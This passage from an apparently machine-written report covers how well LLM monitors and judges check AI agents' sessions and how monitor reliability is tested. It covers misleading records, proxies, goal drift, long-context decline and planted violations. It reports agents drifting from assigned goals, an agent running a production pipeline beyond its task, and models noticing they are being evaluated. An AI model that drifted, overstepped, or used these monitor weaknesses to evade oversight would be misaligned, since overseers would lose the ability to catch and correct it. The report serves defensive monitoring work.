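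With a correct record, all four judges in the main test caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges could still work out the replacement from the two abstracts, but they often didn't:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
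|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Most of the lost catches became passes without comment. Catches stayed low even when the record read "no replacement recorded", which was literally true. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but their false alarms on updated documents also returned to about the level seen with the texts alone. Those judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other.

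The samples are small, so Shah and colleagues compared the same items with and without the record and counted only those whose result changed. Six changes are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level if they all go in the same direction. Gemini lost 22 catches and Claude lost eight, and neither gained any. A second random choice of removed replacements, half of them the same as in the first, gave similar results. But in the pilot, which removed a different set, Claude had lost only one catch out of 11, so a test this small can't rank the judges reliably.

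A simple lookup in the damaged record would catch 24 of the 48 wrong answers. Gemma caught 23 and Gemini 25, so neither did much better than the lookup, while GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 33. In an earlier case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules, judges did worse than a lookup in the same record. Gemma scored 45 points lower than the lookup on catch rate minus false-alarm rate, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 11 points lower, though the smaller gap could be chance.

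That case study is poor evidence that a judge is worse than a lookup, and Shah and colleagues base none of their main findings on it. When people checked 40 of the answers labeled correct, they agreed with only 23. The lookup could also raise only one kind of objection, while the judges could raise several. When the researchers counted only false alarms about whether a rule was valid or applicable, Gemma's gap shrank to 6 points, which could be due to chance.

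The test-claim team can run the same kind of test by putting a wrong time in the summary line and leaving the log unchanged. If the monitor then misses violations that it catches when given only the log, it is relying on the summary line.

A monitor can find the right evidence and still not use it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example of a judge that checked a database and found strong evidence that an agent had completed its task. The judge then ruled that the agent had failed, because it had been told that an expert disagreed.

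### Finding proxies that nobody listed

A matched pair tests only the feature that someone chose to vary. Shah and colleagues matched their replaced and updated documents on dates and title similarity, but found after the test that the abstracts differed. When a new standard kept the old title, its abstract usually repeated much of the old abstract, while an update's abstract rarely did. The judges may have taken that overlap as a sign of replacement. Similarly, the test-claim monitor's verdict could be unaffected by the message's tone but still depend on the number of test runs.

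Edited sessions can also look artificial. If an engineer deletes a test run from the log, later lines may still refer to it, and the monitor may react to the inconsistency instead of the missing run. Rerunning the agent in a copy of the environment is safer because the rest of the log then fits the change. When the team has to edit by hand, it should also give the compliant version a harmless edit of similar size.

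Besides running crude rules over the pairs, the team can train a simple classifier on the wording alone to check whether it can predict the answer. Dong and colleagues did this with questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. Their classifier did no better than chance on situations with tools it hadn't seen, so it couldn't predict the answer from the wording. Even a well-made set of pairs can't show that the monitor treats real sessions the same way. Showing that requires a test in live use.

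A team can look for unlisted proxies by removing part of the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) has judges assess the same customer-service run in full, without the agent's final message, or with all of the agent's messages removed. The test-claim monitor needs a claim to check, so its team would instead replace every closing message with the same plain sentence, "The tests passed." If verdicts change, something about the original messages was affecting them, even if nobody has identified what.

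The team can also test what the verdict depends on by trying to predict it from simple features, such as the length of the session or the version of the agent. They should do this separately for violations and compliant sessions. For example, if the monitor flags long compliant sessions more often than short ones, it may be relying on length.

Language models can suggest candidates too:

- *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and tested them by changing the answers, which left six candidate proxies.
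- *BiasScope* (2026) starts with seven known biases and uses a second model to search for more, in up to four rounds.
- *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generates both the candidate features and the test cases automatically, then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the features that affected its decisions.

A model asked to suggest possible proxies may miss one that it uses itself. Testing a long list also produces false leads. If a team tests 40 irrelevant features at the 5% significance level, about two will seem to matter by chance, so the team should retest each apparent proxy on new matched pairs.

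## What happens to the check during long runs

A monitor's run can be long because one session fills hundreds of thousands of tokens, or because the monitor judges many sessions in the same context. Most experiments on monitors test long single sessions, so the evidence on how a model's own history affects it comes mainly from agents, where researchers first measured goal drift.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

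Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a main goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' emissions low. A competing goal, such as profit, required buying different shares. In some runs, the model received news and emails that favoured the competing goal but contained no instruction to switch. In others, its instructions were to pursue the competing goal first, as a step towards the main one, and to return to the main goal once the fund had reached a set target.

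The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline, and φ_e is the share in the test run, then

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the difference is negative

An agent that makes 80% of its investments in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test run scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers averaged the score over 20 random seeds. Because negative differences count as zero, ordinary variation pushes the average above zero. An agent whose share of goal-aligned investments rose by 0.1 in half the runs and fell by 0.1 in the other half would score 0.05 without having drifted on average, so very small scores are weak evidence of drift.

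When the instructions only stated the goal, agents under outside pressure had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to cut emissions. Explicitly telling agents to pursue only that goal removed most of this drift.

Returning to the main goal after pursuing the other one for a while was harder, even with the explicit instruction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero in all 240 of its runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of trading before the switch, though in the hardest runs it was a little slow to sell the shares it no longer needed. All four models are now old, and the researchers advised against using their simulation to compare newer ones.

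Arike and colleagues' tests of what causes drift matter more for monitors. To check whether drift occurs because the instruction ends up too far back in the context, they replaced the first phase of trading with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone could not explain it.

The other possible explanation was that a model continues the pattern of its own earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's responses with meaningless sentences. Agents drifted more when the history contained more of these sentences, and the models that had drifted most in the original runs tended to be affected most. But an agent that copies a meaningless sentence makes no trades and automatically gets the maximum drift score, so this test measures copying, not the adoption of a rival goal. Most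 of the correlations also weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive".

### Newer agents and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, the newer models stayed at or near zero drift for 30 rounds, and only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

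The researchers then let the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal. When the inherited history included a change of goal after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten rounds. Most of the others knew what the goal was and spent new money correctly, but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

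Some of this may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until it was explicitly told that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve that goal. The takeover test under pressure also used a single GPT-4o mini run as the history. After a second simulation, in which agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, Menon and colleagues concluded that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

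Another of their tests used each model's own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then changed the goal in the original instruction, at the top of the context, to low emissions and ran the model for ten more rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

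### A monitor that reads its own verdicts

Neither team tested monitors, but a monitor that judges one session after another in a single context also builds up a history of its own behaviour. In the running example, one session in 500 is a disagreement case. The chance that 100 sessions in a row contain none is

0.998^100 ≈ 0.82

So in about four runs out of five, the first 100 verdicts fit "flag vague closing messages" exactly as well as the assigned criterion. The instruction still states the criterion, but a monitor that mostly continued the pattern of its earlier verdicts could follow either rule.

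The monitor could also copy an even simpler pattern from its history, because about 99 of those 100 verdicts are "pass". It might then flag less and less, whatever the closing message sounded like. Mistakes could reinforce themselves too, because once the monitor has overlooked a confident false claim, its context contains an example of passing one. The takeover experiments make this plausible, although those models inherited a long series of wrong actions rather than a single mistake among 99 correct verdicts.

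Other differences make the monitor's position easier than the trading agent's. Its instruction doesn't change partway through, and it has no portfolio of old decisions to undo, since each verdict stands alone. Copying earlier outputs can also help a model keep to its goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure stayed on course partly by repeating their own early, correct choices. A history of correct verdicts that includes a few disagreement cases would likewise help the monitor keep applying its assigned criterion.

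### Very long sessions

The best evidence on monitors concerns the length of a single session. Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on violations that appeared either on their own or after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The monitors missed the violations 2 to 30 times more often in the long transcripts.

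Those ratios depend on each monitor's starting rate. A rise from 1% to 30% is thirtyfold, and so is a rise from 0.1% to 3%. But some of the losses were also large in absolute terms. In the worst condition, a monitor that answered without extended reasoning caught only about 5% of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. More reasoning usually helped, though it didn't help GPT-5.4 on one of the tests.

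The problem also occurs outside monitoring. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that models did worse as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors can struggle to tell violations from harmless behavior in much shorter records. The researchers lengthened records of an agent making bank transfers by adding email and file searches, and made a harmless and a violating version of each. Monitors scored every record for suspicion from 1 to 5. The suspicion gap is the average score of the violating records minus the average score of the harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap shrank to nearly zero in records of more than 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored the harmless records higher than the violating ones.

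It's hard to say how much of this is due to length. For two of the four kinds of violation, the monitor separated the records poorly at every length. For two kinds of violation, added material also rose from at most about 10% of the records between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens to 47% of those in the next band. The monitor might have been reacting to that unrelated activity.

Xu's test of leaked customer data isolates the effect of length better, because the extra turns had nothing to do with whether there was a leak. Monitors received a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the two. When Xu extended the sessions from 2 turns to 64, five of the seven monitors stayed level or improved, by up to 9 points of balanced accuracy. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The average over the seven declined smoothly,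 although no individual monitor followed that pattern.

The short-session results did not predict which two would fail. A team therefore has to rerun its matched pairs in logs as long as those the monitor will process, with the decisive events placed at different points.

### Reviewing several actions at once

A related choice arises with real-time monitors, which must approve actions before they run and can review them one at a time or in batches. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of batch size. The researchers took correct sequences of actions from a simulated shop's customer-service desk and from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. In a copy of each sequence, they replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept. Six models then judged both versions in batches of one to eight actions, and the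 batch ended at the same action whatever its size.

Here are two of the models at the shop, where informedness is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Actions per review | Llama 3.3 70B: catch rate | False alarms | Informedness | Claude Opus 4.8: catch rate | False alarms | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
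| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Bigger batches raised the monitor's catch rate because it was rejecting nearly everything, so the catch rate alone makes the monitor look better than it was. In both simulations, all six models did best with one or two actions per review. The shop provided only 31 correct sequences, so its false-alarm rates are rough, but a rise from 13 rejections to 29 is more than a small fluctuation.

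The larger batches in this test contained fewer tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the rise in false alarms. When a monitor reviews eight actions at once, none of them has run, so it can't see what the first seven would have returned. For example, if an agent plans to look up an order and then refund it, the monitor has to decide whether to approve the refund without seeing the order. When the researchers supplied the missing results at the shop, Llama's false-alarm rate for eight actions fell from 94% to 29%. With filler text in place of the results, the rate was 97%. In AppWorld, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and Han and colleagues don't know what caused the rest.

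When the results were supplied, Llama's informedness was higher on eight actions (0.49) than on a single action (0.35). This experiment therefore gives an operator little reason to split up a finished log, which already contains all the results.

### Forgetting, a moved cutoff or a proxy

A monitor that does worse late in a run may have forgotten the check, so that its verdicts no longer depend on the relevant fact. It may still apply the check but need more or less suspicion than before to flag a session. Or it may have adopted a proxy. Suppose the test-claim monitor starts a run by flagging 95% of false claims and 2% of true ones, whatever the closing message sounds like. Later in the run, its flag rates could look like this:

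| Later in the run | False claim, confident | False claim, vague | True claim, confident | True claim, vague | Share of a normal week's violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 95% | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Check forgotten | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cutoff raised | 80% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Proxy adopted | 2% | 95% | 2% | 95% | 76% |

In the figures for the raised cutoff, d′, signal detection theory's measure of discrimination, stays at its starting value of 3.7. A raised cutoff and a proxy look almost the same in the last column, but lowering the cutoff would fix only the first. The disagreement cases show which of the two has occurred.

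Martin and Roger measured a large rise in misses, which could come from forgetting or from a raised cutoff. They adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts but didn't measure the rate precisely. Suppose a monitor's catch rate falls from 95% to 50%. If its false-alarm rate stays at 2%, it has become worse at telling violations from harmless work. If its false-alarm rate has dropped to about 0.01%, it can still tell them apart as well as before, and only its cutoff has changed. Testing the monitor on 200 clean transcripts of the same length would be enough to distinguish the two cases, with about four false alarms expected in the first and probably none in the second.

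The shrinking suspicion gap in *Paranoid Monitors* looks more like forgetting, because moving a cutoff can't separate two groups with the same scores. But the gap is the difference between average scores on a five-point scale, so it also narrows when a monitor grows more suspicious of everything and scores bunch up near 5, even if the violating records still tend to score slightly higher.

Han and colleagues tested for this by asking for scores as well as verdicts. At the shop, all six models became worse at ranking wrong actions above correct ones, largely because the evidence was missing. In AppWorld, five of the six showed no detectable decline in ranking when batches grew from two actions to eight, which suggests that the cutoff shifted. But choosing a new cutoff for the longer batches recovered only 5% to 50% of the loss in the three open models, so a shifted cutoff can't fully explain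 the loss there either.

Xu's two failing monitors ended up near 50% balanced accuracy. A monitor would get that score by answering at random or by passing everything, so the score doesn't show whether these two forgot the rule or stopped flagging.

None of these experiments shows a monitor switching to an easier check during a run. The closest evidence comes from trading agents that copied earlier behaviour. The monitor experiments weren't designed to detect a switch, because they didn't include cases where the assigned check and a specific easier one disagree. They also used transcripts that researchers had assembled for the experiments. No published study seems to have followed one monitor in service over weeks, so nobody can say how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

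### Fresh contexts and shorter pieces

An operator can stop a monitor from copying its own earlier verdicts by giving each session a new context that contains only the rubric and that session's log. With a 2,000-token rubric and logs that average 50,000 tokens, repeating the rubric adds only 4% to what the monitor reads. The evidence for this approach is indirect, since no one seems to have compared a monitor that starts afresh with one that keeps its context between sessions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that managing what stays in the context reduced the damage from long runs in agents that search for information.

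Starting the monitor afresh each session does discard information from earlier sessions. The test-claim monitor doesn't need that information, because each claim is about tests in the same session. A check on behaviour that unfolds over several sessions would need some kind of record of the earlier ones.

A fresh context also doesn't help when a single session is very long. The operator could cut the log into pieces, but a cut may separate the closing message from the evidence. If the last edit comes 20,000 tokens before the closing message and each piece is 100,000 tokens long, a randomly placed cut will separate the edit from the message one time in five. The monitor would then judge the claim without seeing the last edit, and might rely on the message's tone instead. Overlapping the pieces by more than 20,000 tokens would prevent this, but the operator won't know the distance in advance.

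The experiment on batch size supports reviewing one or two actions at a time before they run, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B did better with two at the shop because seeing one more step cleared up some errors it had imagined, while Claude Opus 4.8 did best with one.

### Reminders, repeated review and training

Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with obvious violations but not with the subtler ones in long transcripts. Monitors may miss obvious violations because they have stopped following the instruction, and subtle ones because they don't recognise them, which a general reminder can't fix. A reminder that names the exact check might help more. A single specific sentence helped Xu's monitors a lot, though it was used in short sessions.

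Reviewing the session repeatedly as it grows gives the monitor a chance to judge each action while it is recent, and more frequent reviews caught more violations. They also cost more. If a session has T tokens and the monitor reads everything so far at k evenly spaced points, it reads

T/k × (1 + 2 + … + k) = T(k + 1)/2

tokens in total. Ten reviews of an 800,000-token session come to 4.4 million tokens, or five and a half times the cost of a single reading. False alarms add up as well. If each review had an independent 2% chance of one, ten reviews would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless sessions. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same harmless action tends to mislead the monitor each time.

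Training has had limited success. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with simple violations added. It became much better at finding very similar violations, but its improvement on the harder test was too small to distinguish from chance. They think it had mostly learned to notice commands that looked out of place, which would be an easier check of the kind training tends to teach. Training on artificial business records, where the monitor had to apply a written approval policy, helped slightly on the simple test but worsened its performance on the harder one.

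Han and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on reviews of one and two actions. When it reviewed sequences of eight actions, it still rejected 93.5% of the correct ones. Training on short sequences apparently doesn't prepare a monitor for longer ones.

### A running record of facts

Another way to handle a long session is to have one model read the log and write down what happened, and a second model give the verdict from that record alone. In *Paranoid Monitors*, this kept the suspicion gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in logs of more than 50,000 tokens, where the gap for a single general monitor had almost vanished. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder kinds of violation.

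The comparison overstates the method's benefit, though. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying which facts the first model should collect. The general monitor had instructions to look for anything concerning and not to treat acting without explicit authorisation as suspicious in itself. Some of the improvement must therefore come from specifying what to check. The researchers also found that a very neutral record could leave out whatever made a pattern look wrong, so the second model gave it a low score.

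In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) removed the first of these advantages. Their writer never saw the rule that the reader would later check, and had to record every action with its recipients, amounts and results. They compared how well a 12-billion-parameter model detected violations when reading this record and when reading the full session. They measured AUC, the chance that a violating session gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. The model did significantly better with the record on four of eight sets of rules, and they found no significant difference on the other four.

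For rules that combine several facts, as the test-claim criterion does, the AUC was 0.777 with the record and 0.706 with the full session. A model more than twice the size reached 0.713 on the full session. Most of the gain from using the record came from a single rule, against emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. When the model reading the full session first had to list the relevant actions, it nearly matched the result with the record, at 0.772 against 0.780. Collecting the facts before judging may be what helps, whether or not a separate model does it.

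The number of tokens saved depends on how many checks the operator runs. Eight checks on one session took about 50,000 tokens with a record and 240,000 without. A single check took slightly more with the record (34,000 tokens) than without it (30,100), so the team with one test-claim monitor would save nothing. The median length of these sessions was 27,800 tokens, and nobody has shown that a model can write a reliable record of an 800,000-token session.

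The records failed when the evidence lay deep inside long outputs, when a rule concerned the content of a message, and when the writer hadn't noted who took each action. Not knowing who acted would matter in a coding session where a person and an agent both edit the files. A program could extract most of what the test-claim monitor needs, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that fixed extraction rules, with an AUC of 0.624, did worse than a written account when the rule being checked combined several facts.

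Errors in such a record would at least be easier to notice than a proxy. Suppose the writer leaves out the last edit in 1% of sessions and the last passing run in another 1%. The missing edits would hide about one of the week's 100 violations. The missing runs would cause up to 99 false alarms, roughly doubling the number of alerts. A reviewer who opened any of those sessions would find the passing run in the log.

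## Planting known violations to test a monitor in use

A monitor that does well on matched pairs can still change once it is in use, and a random audit of real traffic finds very few disagreement cases. A team can get around this by planting cases, which means placing sessions whose correct verdicts it already knows among the real ones, so that the monitor judges them as usual.

### How airports test their screeners

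Airports have tested people this way for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was building the method into its new baggage scanners. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspection.

The airport version, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The system adds threats to between 1% and 4% of bag images and records every hit and miss.

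Scores on planted images are useful only if they predict how well screeners find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images, so the scores helped identify better screeners but overstated the share of real threats they caught.

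Reaching a basic standard of reliability took about 100 planted images per screener. The test had to distinguish among hundreds of people with fairly similar skills, so a team watching a single monitor for a large drop in performance needs fewer.

### Rare targets and long watches

Airports also plant threats because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target was present in 1% of searches instead of 50%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists later replications with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training doesn't remove the problem.

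People miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Most of these extra misses come from a shift in how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one, an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the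 eligible results. The shift was greater when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because each confirmed absence taught them how rare targets were.

Long watches produce a similar pattern. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites airport data in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley review decades of such experiments. People often shift their cutoff, but they lose sensitivity mainly when events come quickly and each one takes a lot of processing. Their attention can also lapse completely, so that they guess. In the researchers' own experiment, people judged columns of three-digit readings. Their attention lapsed more often as the task went on, but the effect on their answers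 was small.

### What carries over to an AI monitor

Very little of the human psychology carries over to AI monitors. A monitor with fixed parameters that starts each session in a fresh context can't get tired, and it retains nothing from earlier sessions that could teach it violations are rare. It may have picked up an expectation about how common they are in training, but that expectation won't grow stronger with use. A monitor that keeps its earlier verdicts in context could start copying its own long run of passes. Planting cases would also change that history, so the test would alter the behavior it was measuring.

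A monitor may miss more violations because its cutoff for flagging has moved, so the team should plant compliant cases as well as violations. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary breast-screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

The findings also apply to the people who review a monitor's work. A reviewer who reads passed sessions is looking for a violation that turns up in about one session in 500, nearly as rare as the items that the search-game players usually missed. If the team passes planted alerts on to the reviewers, it can also measure how often they dismiss a correct flag. However, if the reviewers can read 50 sessions a week, twenty planted alerts would take up 40% of one week's capacity.

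Planting known violations is better supported as a way to measure performance than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

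### Choosing the cases

The team should draw its planted violations from the disagreement cases. In the running example, about 16 of 20 typical violations would have vague closing messages, and a monitor that had switched to the proxy would catch all of those. The same monitor would miss all 20 if the team planted confident false claims instead. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represents the items screeners have to find. Similarly, the 20 cases should come from different projects and have their last edits at different depths in the log, because 20 versions of one session would behave more like a single case.

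As with matched pairs, the team should add compliant sessions with the same kinds of edits, half of them with vague messages. If there are 20 of these sessions and a sound monitor flags 2% of true claims, it would flag three or more only 0.7% of the time, so it is reasonable to investigate at three flags.

Someone who doesn't run the monitor should choose where to plant the cases and keep the list of them. An engineer who knows which sessions contain planted cases might unintentionally adjust the rubric until the monitor gets those right. Whoever keeps the list also has to remove alerts on planted cases from the weekly count, or the test will look like a rise in violations.

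Test cases need replacing after use. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the planted images each year, and the hit rate still climbed. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between people. A monitor with fixed parameters doesn't become familiar with a case by judging it. But once someone uses the case to retrain the monitor or puts it in the rubric as an example, it no longer belongs in the test. New cases should be about as hard as the old ones, or the miss rate will change even if the monitor hasn't.

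### Setting the alarm

The team should fix the number of cases and the alarm rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away four misses, or to get worried about two. If a monitor misses each planted case with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least four misses in 20 is

P(4 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)], where P(j) = C(20, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ

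Here C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 20.

| Share of planted cases the monitor misses | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---|
| 5% (a sound monitor) | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

With a new set of 20 cases every week, a sound monitor would set off a false alarm about once every 63 weeks. Setting the alarm at three misses would catch small changes sooner, but false alarms would come about once every 13 weeks, and people would soon stop taking them seriously.

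Finding the same fault with a random audit takes far more work. If the monitor now misses half of the confident false claims, it makes ten such errors among 10,000 sessions. A reviewer would have to read about 3,000 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The planted test takes 20 extra runs of the monitor, plus the work of making the cases, and nobody has to read a log unless the alarm goes off.

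A small random audit is still worthwhile because planted cases have two limits. They cover only the failures someone thought of, so a monitor could pass every week while missing a kind of violation that the team never planted. They also don't give the miss rate in ordinary use, because the team has chosen unusually difficult cases.

### Catching a slow change

The weekly rule counts each week's misses separately. A monitor that misses two or three planted cases week after week is probably getting worse, but it never reaches four in any one week. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total instead. Factories use these charts to notice when a machine is slipping out of adjustment.

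A sound monitor misses one planted case in 20 on average, and one that misses 10% misses two. The team picks a reference value halfway between, 1.5, and updates the total each week:

new total = old total + misses this week − 1.5, or 0 if the result is negative

It raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a run of good weeks from hiding a later decline.

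| Week | Misses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The chart is most useful for small changes. With these settings it gives false alarms about as often as the weekly rule, once in 60 weeks on average. If the monitor's miss rate doubles to 10%, the chart takes an average of 5.7 weeks to detect the change and the weekly rule takes 7.5. At a 15% miss rate the two are nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.8 weeks. These detection times are for a sudden, lasting change. Both methods would take a long time to detect a move from 5% to 6%, and a team that needs to catch changes that small has to plant more cases.

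### Failures inserted into real coding sessions

The closest published equivalent for AI monitors is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), although it tested models on a fixed collection of sessions, not in live service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, had a language model insert one of five kinds of failure into each real coding session: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, or wider safety or security problems. A filter then removed sessions that didn't look plausible. Sixteen models scored the resulting 2,904 sessions for severity from 1 to 10. Each model was told which kind of failure to grade, but not what had been inserted or where.

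The models' scores differed systematically. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge harshly, while Claude models often identified a violation correctly but then discounted it, especially if the work seemed local or internal. Apollo Research gives two examples. In one, an agent told to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

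| Judge | Production run (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cutoff of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither, so a cutoff chosen for one model can't be reused for another. Two examples are too few to show which model is the better monitor. Over the whole collection, Opus 4.8's ranking of the sessions was closest to the ranking by reference score, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

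Some of the weaker models seem to have replaced the check entirely. Gemini 3.5 Flash often scored whether the agent had completed its task instead of looking for violations, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much the same. But this evidence comes from reading the models' explanations, and nobody varied task completion and the violation separately to see which one changed the score.

The reference scores came from language models. Apollo Research built a pipeline of several models that were told what the failure was, and refined it until it matched the team's judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. A judge still scores well by agreeing with that pipeline, which could share the judge's biases. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than either did with the reference. The test-claim monitor mostly avoids this problem because a program can confirm that no passing test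 run came after the last edit.

Inserted failures are useful for comparing judges on the same material, or the same monitor's performance a month apart. They can't show how often failures occur in real use or how serious they usually are, because Apollo Research chose what to insert. The most serious failures were also hard to insert believably, and only 45 sessions reached a severity of 10. Apollo Research reported severity scores but no miss rates, so its results don't show how many violations an operator would miss at a given cutoff.

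### If the monitor recognises a planted case

The main objection to planting violations is that the monitor may treat planted cases differently from real ones. The edit may leave a trace. For example, Apollo Research's editing model sometimes wrote the result of a tool call the agent had never made. A monitor might also infer from the whole session that it is being tested. Language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and some have mentioned this in their written reasoning. Most of that evidence comes from models tested as assistants or agents, so it is unclear how often monitors do the same when they judge another agent's work.

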